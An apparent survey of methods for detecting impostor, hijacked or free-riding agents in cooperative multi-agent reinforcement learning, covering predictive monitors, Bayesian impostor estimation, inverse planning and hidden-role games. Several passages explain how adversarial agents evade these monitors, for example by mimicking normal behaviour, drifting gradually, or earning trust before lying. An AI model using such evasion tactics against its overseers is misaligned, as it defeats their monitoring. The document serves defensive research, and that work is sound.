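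This exchange relies on honest monitors. If B works for a competitor, it can falsely report that an aisle is empty and make a loyal D look guilty, a problem that Fagiolini and colleagues left open. The verdict also doesn't show why a robot broke the rules. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2014) applied the method to simulated forklifts and counted both spontaneous failure and malicious reprogramming as possible causes. The method may also miss a free-rider, because D could spend all day in a parking bay without breaking a traffic rule.

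### Learning what a teammate normally does

Agents trained by reinforcement learning don't follow written rules, so a monitor has to learn their normal behaviour from examples. Kazari and colleagues train their detector after the team has finished learning and the agents' policies are fixed. Each agent trains one neural network per teammate, over 20,000 practice episodes, to predict that teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. Each network is recurrent, so it keeps a memory of earlier observations, and it outputs a probability for every action the teammate could take.

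The monitor then scores what the teammate actually does. Let $p_l(a)$ be the probability that A's network gave to action $a$ at step $l$, and let $a_l$ be the action D took. The *normality score* at step $t$ is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log \frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)},$$

where $w$ is the number of recent steps in the window. During the first few steps, before the window is full, the score is the average so far. A flags D if the score falls below a threshold $\beta$. The score is 0 if D always takes the action that A considered most likely, and it becomes more negative as D's actions become less likely.

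Here is an invented sequence with a window of three steps and a threshold of −1.5. D can drive, lift or wait.

| Step | Drive | Lift | Wait | D's action | Log of the ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Drive | log(0.80/0.80) = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Lift | log(0.30/0.60) = −0.69 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Wait | log(0.10/0.80) = −2.08 | −0.92 |
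| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Wait | log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30 | −1.69 |

D's first wait doesn't trigger an alarm, because the two earlier steps keep the average up. After the second wait the score is (−0.69 − 2.08 − 2.30)/3 = −1.69, and A flags D.

Dividing by the probability of the most likely action prevents A's own uncertainty from counting against D. Suppose A gives each of five actions a probability of 0.2. Without the division, each such step would count as log 0.2, or −1.61, and a run of them would lead A to flag D whatever D did. With the division, each step counts as 0, but A learns nothing about D from it.

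The length of the window is also a compromise. With a short window, one odd action has a large effect, so A needs a lower threshold to avoid false alarms, which delays detection. With a long window, D's earlier good behaviour can hide a recent change.

Each agent needs a network for every teammate, so a team of $n$ agents needs $n(n-1)$ networks. A team of four robots needs 12, and a team of 20 needs 380.

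### How well the predictions exposed an attack

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four settings. Two were battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten units. The third was a game of tag in which three agents hunted a prey, and the fourth had five agents collecting food on an eight-by-eight grid. An adversary attacked one agent, either by choosing its actions or by feeding it false observations. The other agents watched the attacked agent, and an alarm from any of them counted as a detection.

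The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Setting | Adversary chooses the actions | Adversary feeds false observations |
|---|---|---|
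| StarCraft, five units | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, ten units | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Food collection | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft battle, which could last 150 steps, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average to detect either attack, with almost no false alarms. Detection took a larger share of the game in tag. The agents have only five possible actions, which all look about equally likely at the start, so the first few actions reveal little.

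The researchers also trained an adversary that knew the detector and tried to keep the victim's score high. In most settings it could hide only by making the victim act much as it normally would, which limited the damage. In food collection, though, it did as much harm as the most damaging attack and usually escaped detection. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may overlap too little for them to predict each other well, or that the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change ruins it. For example, two robots carrying a crate down a ramp can drop it if one lets go a second early.

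### Actions on a continuous scale

The 2023 detector needs a list of possible actions, but a robot's speed or steering angle can take any value. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around a predicted action $\mu$. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each part of the action normally varies and which parts vary together. The score for an action $a$ becomes

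$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

If the predictions are accurate and the action has $d$ parts, a loyal teammate's score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, whatever the situation. The monitor can therefore watch for a shift away from a known average. It keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM:

$$C_t = \max\left\{0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - k\right\}.$$

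Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the expected mean and standard deviation, and $k$ is an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from building up. Suppose D's action consists of a speed and a steering angle, so $m = -1$ and $\sigma = 1$. With $k = 0.5$ and an alarm threshold of 4, if D scores −3, −2.5 and −4 on successive steps, the total rises to 1.5, 2.5 and 5, and A raises the alarm on the third step.

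A second total, with the sign of $m - z_t$ reversed, detects behaviour that varies less from A's predictions than a real teammate's would. If D does exactly what A predicts every time, its score is always 0 and this total grows by 0.5 per step, passing 4 on the ninth step. The same D would have looked normal under the 2023 score.

Kazari and colleagues tested this version on four simulated tasks: walking robots that carry a package together (Multiwalker), tag, a more complicated chase with places to hide (World Comm), and a row of pistons that move a ball (Pistonball). The table gives the AUC for three attacks. It also gives the reward the team lost, as a percentage of its loss under the most damaging attack.

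| Task | Most damaging attack | Random actions | Small changes to normal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 | 0.995 (66%) | 0.674 (32%) |
| Tag | 0.993 | 0.843 (91%) | 0.653 (31%) |
| World Comm | 0.995 | 0.677 (66%) | 0.884 (27%) |
| Pistonball | 0.999 | 0.997 (18%) | 0.581 (9%) |

The researchers' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. Random actions in World Comm did about two thirds as much damage as the worst attack, yet the detector separated them from normal behaviour only moderately well.

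The adapted version of the 2023 detector, used for comparison, divides each part of the action into intervals. Its AUC against the most damaging attack ranged from 0.758 to 0.972, though it did better against small changes in tag (0.858) and World Comm (0.913). It also needed far larger networks. With nine parts and three intervals for each, a network must output $3^9 = 19{,}683$ probabilities, while the Gaussian version outputs 54 numbers.

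The later work also reduced the number of networks. If the agents' observations have the same format and are similar enough, all the observers of one agent can share a single network, so 20 robots need 20 networks instead of 380. Sharing networks hardly changed the results. Another test used a monitor that checked only for anything unusual in its own observations, without using its teammates' actions. Its AUC was between 0.5 and 0.61, so the monitor needs data on those actions.

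### Agents that stand out from the rest

A monitor could also compare teammates with each other, without predicting each action. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tried this on simulated traffic lights that had learned to exchange information with their neighbours. The detector summarises each light's behaviour over a whole run, including how varied its actions are and how it moves from one situation to the next. It combines this summary with statistics about the light's communication, then looks for lights that differ from the others. Between 10% and 30% of the lights were under attack. Some attacked lights always showed the same signal, some received inverted queue counts or noisy sensor readings, and some acted together.

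The results depended heavily on the attack. The best version of the detector had an average AUC of 0.581 with 25 lights and 0.727 with 100. With 100 lights, it was good at finding lights that were stuck on one signal (0.905) or acting together (0.889), but it did little better than chance against inverted counts (0.571) and sensor noise (0.541). A version that used only the communication statistics scored 0.340, which means attacked lights usually looked more trustworthy than loyal ones.

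A detector with a high AUC can still make many false accusations. In its best results, the detector achieved an AUC of 0.982 with ten of 100 lights under attack. Murimi gave it the true share of attacked lights, which a real monitor wouldn't have, so it flagged exactly ten. On average, two or three of those ten were not under attack.

Ranking the lights by reward, the equivalent of suspecting D for its low delivery count, worked no better than chance. A light may get a low reward because of congestion that began at another crossing.

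### Using oneself as the model

If all the robots run the same program, A can use its own program as a model of D. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes that an agent run its own policy from its neighbour's position and check whether the neighbour's behaviour matches. The agent uses the result to decide whether to accept the neighbour's messages. It starts with a trust of 1.0 in every neighbour and revises this after each step by comparing the neighbour's last message with what the neighbour then did.

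In the experiments, a team had to cover as much of a grid as possible while one self-interested agent sent messages that harmed the others. Piazza and Behzadan compared their trust method with a filter that had learned what cooperative messages normally look like. The filter became ineffective when the cooperative agents trained further alongside the self-interested one and changed how they communicated. The change did not affect the trust method, which judges messages by the sender's conduct and requires no extra training. However, Piazza and Behzadan acknowledge that their method is prone to distrust and sometimes rejects messages from cooperative agents.

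For example, suppose A measures trust as the share of D's actions that match what A would have done. On one step in five, a loyal D steers around an obstacle that A can't see, so its trust score is about 0.8. If A ignores messages from any robot that scores below 0.9, it will ignore D's warnings about the obstacles.

The method requires the agents to have the same policy or access to each other's policies. If D is on standby and A applies its own policy for a carrier, A will misjudge what D should do. The method can also fail when two routes are equally good and A's policy always picks the left one, because a loyal D that goes right will look untrustworthy.

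A can also be too trusting when it uses itself as the model. If A and D have the same fault in their programs, A will expect D's mistakes and not flag them. If A would rest to save its battery, it will treat D's resting as normal. An impostor that knows the policy can also follow it until A trusts its messages, and then send a false one.

### One score, several causes

A surprising action isn't necessarily a disloyal one. Suppose A expects D to drive straight on with a probability of 0.9 and to turn left with a probability of 0.05, and D turns left. The score is ln(0.05/0.9) ≈ −2.89 whether D has found a shorter route, has a jammed wheel or is taking the boxes to a competitor's van. It depends only on how likely the action is for a normal D, so A still needs likelihood ratios to compare explicit hypotheses about D's allegiance.

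For some purposes the cause doesn't matter. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) treats malfunction, hijacking and deliberate deviation as a single threat. Its method learns a plan for the whole team that still works under such interference, without identifying the agents responsible. Like STEAM's substitutions, this does not settle what to do about D.

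Disloyal behaviour may also cause no surprise. The predictors of Kazari and colleagues learn whatever the trained team does, good or bad. If D learned during training to stand in a corner while the others worked, A's network will predict this, and D will get a good score for it. D would look suspicious only if it started carrying boxes. Kazari and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from how they train the networks.

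A monitor can keep updating its model to accept new strategies, but it may then also learn to accept a disloyal teammate's behaviour. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which compares agents' internal activations with a pattern for normal agents, acknowledges that undetected bad agents can contaminate this pattern, and updates it gradually to reduce the risk. Gradual updating offers less protection against an agent that also changes gradually. If A retrains its model every night, D can deliver one box an hour fewer each day. After two weeks, D will have dropped from 20 boxes an hour to six, and A will expect about six.

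## Inferring which side a teammate is on

To tell whether D has a jammed wheel or is following a competitor's orders, A needs to know how D would act in each case. A will rarely have recordings of D working for a competitor to learn from, but it can work out what a robot with that goal would do.

### Inverse planning

*Inverse planning* assumes that agents choose actions that serve their goals reasonably well. The observer lists the goals an agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would act, and checks which goal best predicts what the agent did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. She could have eaten sooner at either of the first two, so she probably prefers Mexican food, and she must have known that the Mexican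 truck was there.

The calculation needs a rule for how well agents choose. A common one is

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward that an agent with goal $g$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks its best action, from acting at random when $\beta$ is 0 to almost never making a mistake when $\beta$ is very large. The observer uses these probabilities as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

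Unlike a learned predictor, this method works in situations where A has never seen D, and for goals that D has never shown. But A has to include the right goals in its list and know how much effort each action takes. If A doesn't know that an aisle is blocked, it will take D's detour as a sign of preference.

### Who is working with whom

With two agents, an observer only has to ask whether they are cooperating. Three agents can group themselves in five ways, because they may all work together, all work alone, or form any of three pairs that leave one out. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, developed a form of inverse planning for such groups. It builds every possible arrangement from a few parts:

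- A *base policy* ignores the other agents. For example, the agent moves at random or heads for whatever looks best nearby.
- In *joint planning*, the members of a team plan as if a single agent controlled them all and wanted the highest total reward for the team. Each member then does its part of that plan.
- In a *best response*, an agent predicts what the others will do and chooses what is best for itself.
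- The *replace* operation takes some agents' predicted behaviour and makes it part of the environment, which leaves a smaller game for the remaining agents to plan in.

An observer can combine these parts into a hierarchy. To model a traitor in a group of three, it computes a joint plan for all three, assumes that two of them follow their parts of the plan, and has the third choose its best response to them. A free-riding D fits this pattern because it relies on the others to do their share and then does what is best for itself.

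The observer starts with a probability for each hierarchy $h$ and updates it after a series of actions:

$$P(h \mid s, a) \propto P(h) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, h).$$

In the heavy crate example from the discussion of defection, C and D have to lift the crate together to earn its full value. Suppose A sees D turn towards the crate and considers two hypotheses.

If D is planning jointly with C, the crate is worth 8 to the pair and small boxes are worth 4. If D is planning for itself and expects C to carry small boxes, the crate is worth 1 to D and small boxes are worth 2. With $\beta = 1$, D turns towards the crate with probability 0.98 under joint planning and 0.27 under selfish planning. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7, so if A starts with even odds and sees D turn towards the crate, it assigns a probability of 0.78 to D cooperating with C. With $\beta = 5$ the ratio is about 149, because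 A assumes that D hardly ever makes a mistake. A's confidence therefore depends heavily on how competent it thinks D is.

Shum and colleagues tested the method on a hunting game with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. A hunter who catches a hare earns 1 point. Stags run away, and at least two hunters must enter a stag's square at the same moment to catch it, but they then split 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything. In each of nine scenes, 37 people watched the hunters make a few moves. At three points in each scene, before the hunters had caught anything, the participants rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating.

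The program's judgments followed people's closely, and a single move was often enough to show which hunters were working together. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and the people's and the program's judgments both changed quickly. The program was generally more confident than the people, who changed their estimates more gradually. In one scene people recognised a team sooner than the program, which began with equal probabilities for all the arrangements, perhaps because people expect cooperation more often than that. In a second experiment, people predicted the hunters' next moves. The program's predictions correlated with theirs at more than 0.7 and did better than a model in which hunters only respond selfishly to each other.

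These experiments measured agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about who is cooperating. The hunters in a team also had to converge on the same square, which makes teams fairly easy to recognise. Calculating the plans takes a great deal of computation in large groups. The method infers whom a hunter plans with but assumes that all hunters want prey. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't easily represent punishment or dislike. To consider that D might be a saboteur, A would have to add a hypothesis in which D wants the boxes to arrive late.

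### When something else explains the action

Inverse planning usually explains a choice by the agent's desires and the physical effort involved. Chen and colleagues added the relationship between the people. Suppose Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito. They may be very close, but they may also be very hungry, or have no knife to cut it with. The model treats the pair as one agent that weighs the value of an action against its cost, and the cost has two parts:

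$$C(a) = \text{effort}(a) + \text{risk}(a)\,(1 - I)^{\gamma}.$$

The risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, for instance through saliva. $I$ is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how fast intimacy reduces the discomfort.

We can use invented numbers to see how the explanations compete. The burrito is worth 3 to the pair, the risk of sharing bites is 4, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The pair can share bites, fetch a knife or leave. If fetching the knife takes 1 unit of effort, a close pair ($I = 0.9$) shares bites with probability 0.62 and a distant pair ($I = 0.1$) with probability 0.06, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If the knife is far away and fetching it takes 4 units, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.29 and the ratio falls to about 3, so sharing bites is weaker evidence of closeness when the alternative takes more effort.

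If D leaves a box on a storeroom shelf, that likewise suggests shirking only to the extent that D could have reached the box with little effort. A therefore has to know what else D could have done, but in everyday situations nobody supplies a list of alternatives. Chen and colleagues had a language model propose alternatives and score each for how well it met the goal, how much effort it took and how much risk it involved. A separate probabilistic model then did the inference.

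In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and judged the characters' desires, their relationship or the physical obstacles they faced. The stories were first about food, and later also about touch, personal space and private information. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average changes of opinion. A version without the discomfort term missed the effect of relationships, and a version with only that term couldn't account for hunger or distance. The correlations are so high partly because averaging over many people and stories removes most of the noise.

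Closeness isn't the same as loyalty, though. Chen and colleagues point out that coworkers can care a great deal about each other's success while keeping a formal relationship. An impostor could also be on friendly terms with everyone. The useful part of this work for a monitor is how it divides the credit for an action among several causes.

### Bayesian Adversary Estimation

A method that looks for saboteurs directly comes from do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *It Is Among Us*. Their Bayesian Adversary Estimation, or BAE, is for a robot that has joined a team of strangers and knows that one of them is an impostor. The robot needs a model of the task but no recordings of earlier impostors. It works as follows:

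1. The robot gives each teammate the same probability of being the impostor.
2. It simulates many ways in which the task could continue and arranges them in a search tree. For each simulation it draws one teammate as the suspect, using the current probabilities. The robot's simulated moves try to raise the team's reward, and the suspect's moves try to lower it. All the other teammates count as part of the environment.
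3. The robot picks its own best action from the tree. It also reads off a table that gives, for each action $a$ the impostor could take next, the reward $Q(a)$ that the team could then expect.
4. It turns the table into probabilities. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward,

$$P(a \mid \text{impostor}) = \frac{r_{\max} - Q(a)}{\sum_{a'} \bigl(r_{\max} - Q(a')\bigr)},$$

so the actions that hurt the team most are the ones an impostor is most likely to take.

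5. It observes what each teammate really does and multiplies that teammate's probability by the probability that an impostor would have done the same. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and returns to step 2.

As the robot's suspicion of one teammate grows, it treats that teammate as the impostor in more of its simulations. It therefore plans against the most likely impostor before it is certain who the impostor is.

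In the worked example, the robot has three teammates and the highest reward is 1. The team can expect 0.891 if the impostor goes left and 0.321 if it goes right. The differences from 1 are 0.109 and 0.679, so an impostor goes left with probability 0.138 and right with probability 0.862. The robot then sees two teammates go left and the third go right. All three started at one third, so the third teammate's new probability is

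$$\frac{0.862}{0.138 + 0.138 + 0.862} \approx 0.76.$$

The paper prints 0.74 because it rounds the intermediate results.

### What loyal teammates would have done

BAE's update asks how likely an impostor was to go right, but not how likely a loyal teammate was to do the same. Bayes' rule needs both. If teammate $i$ is the only impostor, all the others are loyal, so the evidence consists of one impostor's action and everyone else's loyal actions. Dividing by the probability that everyone is loyal leaves

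$$P(i \text{ is the impostor} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(i) \times \frac{P(a_i \mid \text{impostor})}{P(a_i \mid \text{loyal})}.$$

Leaving out the denominator of the likelihood ratio gives the right answer only if a loyal teammate is equally likely to take each observed action. Suppose instead that loyal teammates go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The ratio is then 0.138/0.8 = 0.17 for going left and 0.862/0.2 = 4.31 for going right. The probability that the third teammate, who went right, is the disloyal one is 4.31/(0.17 + 0.17 + 4.31), or about 0.93.

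The correction can also clear a suspect. Suppose loyal teammates can't see the box on the left, so they go right 95% of the time. The third teammate's probability then drops to 0.14, and the probabilities for the two that went left rise to 0.43 each, even though left was the more helpful direction. A robot that knows only what hurts the team would accuse the wrong teammate. In the main experiments, BAE's robot had full knowledge of its teammates' types and abilities, so it could probably have estimated how a loyal teammate would act.

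BAE also assumes that there is exactly one impostor. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the teammates, so in a completely loyal team somebody still ends up as the chief suspect. To avoid this, the robot can add the hypothesis that nobody is an impostor. Give that hypothesis a prior probability of 0.7, and each teammate 0.1. With loyal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as before, the third teammate's probability after the same three actions is

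$$\frac{0.1 \times 4.31}{0.7 + 0.1 \times (0.17 + 0.17 + 4.31)} \approx 0.37,$$

and the probability that everyone is loyal is still 0.60. Most of the earlier 0.93 came from being certain that there was an impostor to find.

### How well it found the impostor

The test of BAE used a simulated world where robots collect boxes on a grid. Each robot has a skill level, and a group can load a box only if its members' levels add up to at least the box's weight. An impostor tried to keep the team from collecting boxes. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true impostor over 50 runs, along with the probability from guessing at random. OEATA-A is an earlier method for finding adversaries. AGA and ABU compare each teammate with ready-made behaviour templates, which in this test included an impostor.

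| Scenario | Guess | BAE | AGA | ABU | OEATA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two suspects, one box, small grid | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Two suspects, five boxes | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Four suspects, five boxes | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Four suspects, boxes that mostly need cooperation | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

BAE does better than guessing in every scenario, but its result is strong only in the smallest one. With four suspects, it assigns about a third of the probability to the true impostor and the rest to loyal robots. At the significance level that do Carmo Alves and colleagues chose, BAE also had no clear advantage over the other methods with two suspects and five boxes, or over AGA with four suspects and the same kind of boxes.

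They explain that BAE is slow to distinguish loyal robots from impostors when both mostly take the same actions, as often happens when the only choices are to move or load. Their impostor was also rather naive, because it treated every teammate as a simple robot and didn't consider that one might be looking for it. Simulating each suspect in a separate tree brought no significant improvement.

*Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary* (Shafipour and Fallah) describes OEATA-A, in which the monitor keeps a large set of guesses about each teammate, such as how far it can see and whether it prefers heavy boxes or distant ones. The monitor uses each guess to predict which box the teammate will collect next. It gives points to guesses that predict well and replaces those that fail several times in a row. Whenever anyone completes a task, the monitor adds up each teammate's points and raises the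 suspicion count of any teammate whose total is zero. It marks any teammate with a count above zero as the adversary.

This amounts to suspecting any agent that never finishes a predictable task. Do Carmo Alves and colleagues object that it often mistakes idle or less capable agents for adversaries. In the storeroom, if D were on standby, it would collect no boxes and earn no points, so A would flag it. Taken literally, the rule also makes suspects of agents that are still working. When B delivers the first box of the day, C and D are still on their way and have no points, so both become suspects. Shafipour and Fallah describe no step that lowers the count again.

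The evidence about OEATA-A conflicts. In its original test, with one adversary among six teammates, it made fewer errors than a standard method for planning under uncertainty, and its errors fell as the number of boxes grew. In the comparison with BAE, its estimate stayed at a pure guess. Do Carmo Alves and colleagues attribute this to the method updating its guesses about an agent only after that agent completes a task, which their impostor never did. But as originally described, the method raises suspicion when any agent completes a task, so an impostor that collected nothing should have been easy to flag. The two papers may describe different versions of the program.

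### How fast evidence builds up

One action rarely shows which side D is on, so A has to combine evidence from many. Suppose A records whether D takes each opportunity to carry a box. A loyal robot takes 90% of them, missing the rest because it is blocked or busy, and a free-rider takes 60%. A then multiplies the odds that D is free-riding by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, each time D carries a box, and by 0.4/0.1, or 4, each time D passes up an opportunity.

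It's easier to add the logarithms of these ratios than to multiply them. If a free-rider takes a fraction $p$ of its opportunities and a loyal robot takes $q$, each observation of a free-rider adds, on average,

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the logarithm of the odds. For $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$ this is 0.311. To go from even odds to 99 to 1, A needs a total of $\ln 99 = 4.60$, and 4.60/0.311 is about 15 observations. A subtler free-rider, at 80%, adds only 0.044 each time, and A needs about 104. The table also includes a robot that takes only 30%, like the D that delivered 6 boxes when the others delivered about 20.

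| Share of opportunities the free-rider takes | Effect of a carried box on the odds | Effect of a missed box | Observations from even odds to 99 to 1 | Observations from 1 to 9 to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | × 1/3 | × 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 60% | × 2/3 | × 4 | 15 | 22 |
| 80% | × 8/9 | × 2 | 104 | 153 |

Halving the gap between the free-rider and a loyal robot roughly quadruples the number of observations when the gap is small. Here, cutting it from 30 percentage points to 10 multiplies the number by seven. The prior matters less. If A starts with odds of 1 to 9, because free-riders are rare, it needs only about half as many observations again. (Whether 99 to 1 is enough to act on depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

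It also takes time to establish that a robot is loyal. If D is loyal and takes 90% of its opportunities, the odds that it is loyal reach 99 to 1 after about 21 observations if a free-rider would take 60%, and after about 126 if a free-rider would take 80%.

These figures are averages, and individual cases vary a lot. The odds reach 107 to 1 if a free-rider carries 9 of 15 boxes, as expected, but only 18 to 1 if it carries 10. The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent. If D passes up five boxes in a row because the same pallet is blocking its aisle, A has only one independent observation, and counting it as five multiplies the odds by 1,024 instead of 4.

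A wrong standard can do even more harm. Suppose loyal robots in D's part of the storeroom take only 75% of their opportunities because the aisles are narrow, but A still uses 90% for a loyal robot and 60% for a free-rider. The average change is now +0.042 per observation, so after about 108 observations A will typically be 99% sure that a loyal D is free-riding, and more data will make the mistake worse. If a weak motor would also make D carry 60% of the boxes, A can't distinguish a weak motor from free-riding by counting boxes, however many observations it makes.

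### Hidden-role games

Board games such as Mafia and Avalon test this kind of inference against opponents who are trying to prevent it. A minority of players secretly work against the rest and know who their partners are, while most of the loyal players know only their own role.

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon. Three of the players are loyal and two are spies. In each round, the players vote on which two or three of them to send on a mission, and any spy on the mission can secretly make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail. The loyal players win if three missions succeed, unless one of the spies, the Assassin, then identifies Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the spies are.

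There are 60 ways to assign the roles, and DeepRole keeps a probability for each. It updates them with Bayes' rule, using its own strategy to calculate how likely each player was to act as they did in each role. Then it sets the probability of any impossible assignment to zero. It needs this step because it calculates the likelihoods for each player separately. If players 1 and 2 go on a mission that fails, at least one of them must have sabotaged it, but the separate likelihoods still allow both to be loyal.

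The same example shows how much a player gains from knowing its own role. An outside observer starts with ten possible pairs of spies, and the failure narrows these to seven. If player 1 is an ordinary loyal player, it starts with six possible pairs, and the failure narrows these to three. All three include player 2, so player 1 knows that player 2 is a spy.

DeepRole learned only by playing against copies of itself, but it did well with people on a website for Avalon players. When it joined four humans, its side won 60.0% of 80 games, compared with 48.1% for a fifth human. As a loyal player it won 51.4% of 37 games, compared with 40.3% for a human, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance. It played without reading the chat or saying anything. Its beliefs quickly converged on the true spies in games where three missions succeeded, but it often failed to identify them in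 games where three missions failed.

The game in *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) adds movement and limited sight. Four crew members collect fuel for a spaceship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. From time to time, all the players meet and vote on whether to lock someone up. With a standard learning method, the impostor came to dominate in all ten training runs. The researchers then trained the agents to predict each player's role from their own memory and, during training, gave the part of the program that evaluates actions access to the true roles. With these changes, the crew came out ahead in five of ten runs, three mainly by voting out the impostor and two by finishing the fuel collection. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one helped.

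In one episode, the impostor stayed close to a crew member and tried to freeze it but missed. The others couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and they voted out the crew member. After the impostor missed a second target, that target voted against it almost continuously, and another crew member eventually joined in. The target had evidence that the others lacked but could share it only by voting.

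Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, calculated how well loyal players can do against the best possible impostors. The loyal players choose a strategy first, and the impostors know it and respond as well as they can, which includes imitating loyal players. This order matters because if the impostors had to choose first, the loyal players could agree on a password that the impostors didn't know, and everyone's side would be public after one round.

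Under these rules, even perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee a win for the loyal side. In five-player Avalon without special roles, it wins only 30% of games when both sides play as well as possible and can send private messages. With Merlin, it wins two thirds. In games among five copies of DeepRole, with Merlin but no communication, the loyal side won 34.4%. The two figures for games with Merlin don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that messages help the loyal side a lot. In the worst possible game with five players and two impostors, loyal players who would always win if roles were public win only one time in ten, because they can only guess which of the ten possible pairs is working against them.

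A small change to the setting can remove the problem. In another of their examples, two loyal players and one impostor draw role cards and then elect a winner. The loyal side wins if it elects one of its own members. If the two loyal cards are identical, the impostor can claim to hold one, and the loyal side can't win more than two thirds of the time. But if one loyal card is red and the other is blue, the loyal side can always win by having everyone announce a colour. If the impostor says "red", two players have said "red", so the one who said "blue" must be loyal. The same reasoning applies if it says "blue", and if it names neither colour, it reveals that it is the impostor. The colours solve the problem even though they have nothing to do with what anyone does in the game.

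## Why behaviour often does not reveal intent

If robot D would carry the same share of the boxes whether it had a weak motor or was free-riding, robot A can't tell which is the cause by counting boxes. This is because D's actions depend on its abilities as well as its intent.

### From actions to goals

1. What an agent does depends on its goals, its beliefs, its abilities and its decision procedure, meaning the way it turns the other three into a choice.
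2. Different combinations of these can produce exactly the same actions.
3. An observer who sees only the actions can't tell which combination produced them.
4. Some of these combinations contain different goals, so the actions alone don't fix the goal.

For example, if D is idle, it may want the boxes moved but have a dead motor or mistakenly believe it is on standby, or it may just want to save its battery.

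People infer intent from ambiguous behaviour by making assumptions. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of a woman walking towards the office kitchen with a mug. We conclude that she wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen, even if we know that it has just run out. This assumes that she acts sensibly on her beliefs and isn't just returning a dirty mug. Pöppel and Kopp quote earlier researchers on inverse planning, who called the problem "ill-posed" and said that solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what agents have in mind.

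This conclusion applies only when A has nothing but D's actions to go on. If A also knows D's beliefs, abilities and decision procedure, it can often work out D's goal, but getting that knowledge is difficult.

### Every policy fits every goal

A cannot infer D's intent from D's behaviour alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by observing them.

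In one model, a person has a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A further assumption is that the observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

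Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ regardless. Other pairs also fit in which the reward does make a difference. Here are three for a D that always rests:

| Type of D | Value of resting | Value of carrying | How D chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
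| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Rests whatever the values are |

The anti-rational D would rather carry boxes but always does what it likes least. Any account of an agent has an opposite of this kind. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose A has a sensible explanation of D's behaviour, in which D wants the boxes delivered and occasionally makes a mistake. The same behaviour fits equally well with D wanting the boxes to stay on the shelves and nearly always failing to keep them there.

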